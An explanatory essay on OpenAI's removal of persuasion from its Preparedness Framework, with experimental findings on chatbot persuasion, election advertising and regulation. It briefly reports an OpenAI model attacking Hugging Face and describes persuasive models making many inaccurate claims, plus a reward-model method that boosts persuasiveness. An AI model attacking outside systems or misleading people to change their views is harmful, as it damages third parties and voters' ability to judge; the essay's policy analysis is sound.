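OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each level of ability requires. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. Staff would grade each model from low to critical in each area, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades after safeguards were medium or lower.

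The persuasion grades compared a model with human work. Strong persuasion, such as a doorstep conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes people a lot of effort, which limits how much of it there is. A model can produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill with almost no effort.

| Grade | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
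| Medium | Like a typical opinion piece, or a talk with a random person | Cheap help for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. The line between medium and high was among the vaguest, and it mattered most because OpenAI could release only models graded medium or lower. Researchers can compare a chatbot with a random person, but it is hard to say how an experiment would compare one with a country-wide change agent. In August 2024 OpenAI graded GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

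### Why OpenAI dropped it

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be on the list, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
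- Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The definition of severe harm was probably a major reason. It is based on deaths and financial damage, so a manipulated election would qualify only if violence or economic collapse followed. California's law on frontier models has the same limit. It is debatable whether a manipulated election can be remedied, since people may change their minds back within months while the winner stays in office for years.

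Shyam Krishna, who studies AI policy at the research institute RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for dangers that don't meet the five criteria but deserve study. The list includes nuclear weapons, although OpenAI admits that nobody can study them fully without classified information. Persuasion is not on the list, which makes it the only one of the four original areas to disappear entirely. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* singled out this removal as the one big unacceptable change.

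### What took its place

OpenAI now relies on other measures. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, rules out manipulating people's political views. Staff investigate misuse, including influence operations, in which a government or group secretly tries to steer public opinion. OpenAI also helps run C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California.

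These measures apply to customers and the wider world, and none of them limits how persuasive a model may become. The abilities that OpenAI's framework still tracks can lead the company to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, shortly after another of its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

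OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's grade in *Path to Astra* in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

The EU's code of practice has meanwhile brought the subject back by requiring its signatories to treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. The framework sets out three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring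 after release often deals with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. The code allows alternatives to capability tiers only for risks outside its fixed list, which includes manipulation, so the AI Office could ask OpenAI for something more definite. However, the published document is a summary, and the full version may contain more.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but made no commitment because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. Both companies have signed the European code, so they too have to assess manipulation in some form.

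### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on the subject appeared in *Science* in December 2025, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the average set-up moved people by 9.4 points.

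| Change | Extra effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Sending the reply that a scoring model expects to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

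The researchers trained their own scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop increased its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

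Hackenburg and colleagues attribute about half of the explainable differences in persuasive effect to the number of factual claims a model makes. Of the 466,769 claims checked, 81% were rated accurate, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. Inaccuracy itself did not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims and persuaded people no better.

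*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 5 for random members of the public, 7 for professional canvassers and 8 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

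The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate test with real money, a conversation with AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

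These results weaken OpenAI's case on two of its five criteria. Researchers can measure persuasion, and AI persuasion looks new in how little it costs, if not in kind. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers in the study earned, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £33 million. An AI can hold them for a tiny fraction of that.

OpenAI would now find it difficult to comply with the first version of the framework. That version's benchmark for medium persuasion risk was a typical conversation with a random person, and current models, including OpenAI's own, are far more persuasive than that. OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards bring the risk grade back down, or dispute what counts as a "country-wide change agent", the benchmark for high risk.

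### Outside the experiments

These studies paid participants to talk about politics, but a campaign has to get strangers to reply, and most people ignore political messages. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

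A rough calculation shows how much reach and timing matter. Suppose a campaign gets 100,000 people to chat with its AI in a state where 5 million vote, and each one-point shift means one person in a hundred changes their vote. This probably overstates the effect, because most voters have party loyalties that one conversation about one issue won't overcome. Chats held ten months before the election would change about 1,900 votes and move the margin between the candidates by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same chats on the last evening would change 12,900 votes and move the margin by about half a point. That could decide a close race, though few campaigns could reach 100,000 willing people in one evening.

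There is less evidence on AI persuasion about candidates than about issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study of more than 2,000 people. A chat of about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This result also comes from an experiment rather than a real campaign.

The visible use of AI in the American midterms of November 2026 was different. By one count, which Nieman Lab reported from Poynter, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements. That is perhaps 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected for the whole election cycle. Some ads used AI pictures instead of stock footage, and one showed a Senate candidate in Texas giving a speech he never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project,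 which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

A test of persuasive ability would not have identified the risk of these ads. A fabricated speech works because viewers believe it is real, and making one takes a good video generator rather than a model that argues well.

### Usage rules and election law

A charity, a political party and a foreign intelligence service can all send voters the same message. A developer testing a model before release can't know who will use it, but after release it can notice that one customer is holding thousands of near-identical conversations with voters. OpenAI's preference for monitoring therefore makes sense. Similarly, a streaming service can detect fake listening more easily than the company that generated the song.

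Legislators can also require things that a developer can't. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisers to show who paid for an ad and have restricted the use of personal data to target ads. The limit on personal data protects privacy, but the British experiments suggest it does little against persuasion, because personal information added only 0.4 points. The International AI Safety Report noted that labels haven't reduced manipulation either, but they tell voters who is speaking, which voters are entitled to know even if it doesn't change their minds.

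American law is less developed in this area. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law that would have made large platforms block deceptive election videos, ruling that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He had earlier blocked most of another Californian law on such videos on free-speech grounds. Disclosure rules are easier to defend in American courts than bans on content, but those written for advertisements may not cover a private chat with a bot.

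Usage rules have a different weakness, because the company that writes them can change them. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* says the strictest principles stayed the same, but voters had no say in the revision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain political power just by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A ban on campaigning also applies to small charities and local activists, who could otherwise use a cheap, skilled advocate against richer opponents.

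### A threshold for persuasive power

Supporters of a persuasion threshold can point to the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's own training made the later version more persuasive, not its size or anything customers did. The training also reduced the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI could have measured both effects before release with a few thousand paid participants. Election officials could not have done so, because the model was not yet public.

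It is harder to say what a developer should do once a model crosses the threshold. Withholding the model would be drastic, because the same skill also raises money for children and could help a doctor persuade a patient to take her medicine. The developer could instead train the model to refuse to argue for candidates, or to give shorter replies in political discussions. An AI that writes at human length and speed has no advantage over a good debater, but shorter replies would also give users less information when they want it.

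These safeguards apply only to the developer's own products. Anyone can download the small Llama model, tune it for persuasion and run it without supervision. Training it took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, a thirteenth of the European threshold for models with systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the Californian one, so neither law's safety duties would cover that use. Customers may be able to tune larger models too. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that its staff had tuned for each kind of misuse. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised the 2025 version of its safety framework because it no longer required safety tests of tuned models.

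It is better to test models for accuracy than for persuasive power. People in the follow-up study could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, so readers can't do the checking themselves. Developers can check accuracy, and improving it doesn't have to make a model less persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, training on successful conversations made open models about 5 points more accurate without reducing their effect on opinions.

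Such a test could produce a published figure for voters, campaign regulators and rival developers to use, without any rule that blocks a release. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious body to run it because its staff helped carry out both sets of experiments, but misinformation may fall outside its narrowed remit.
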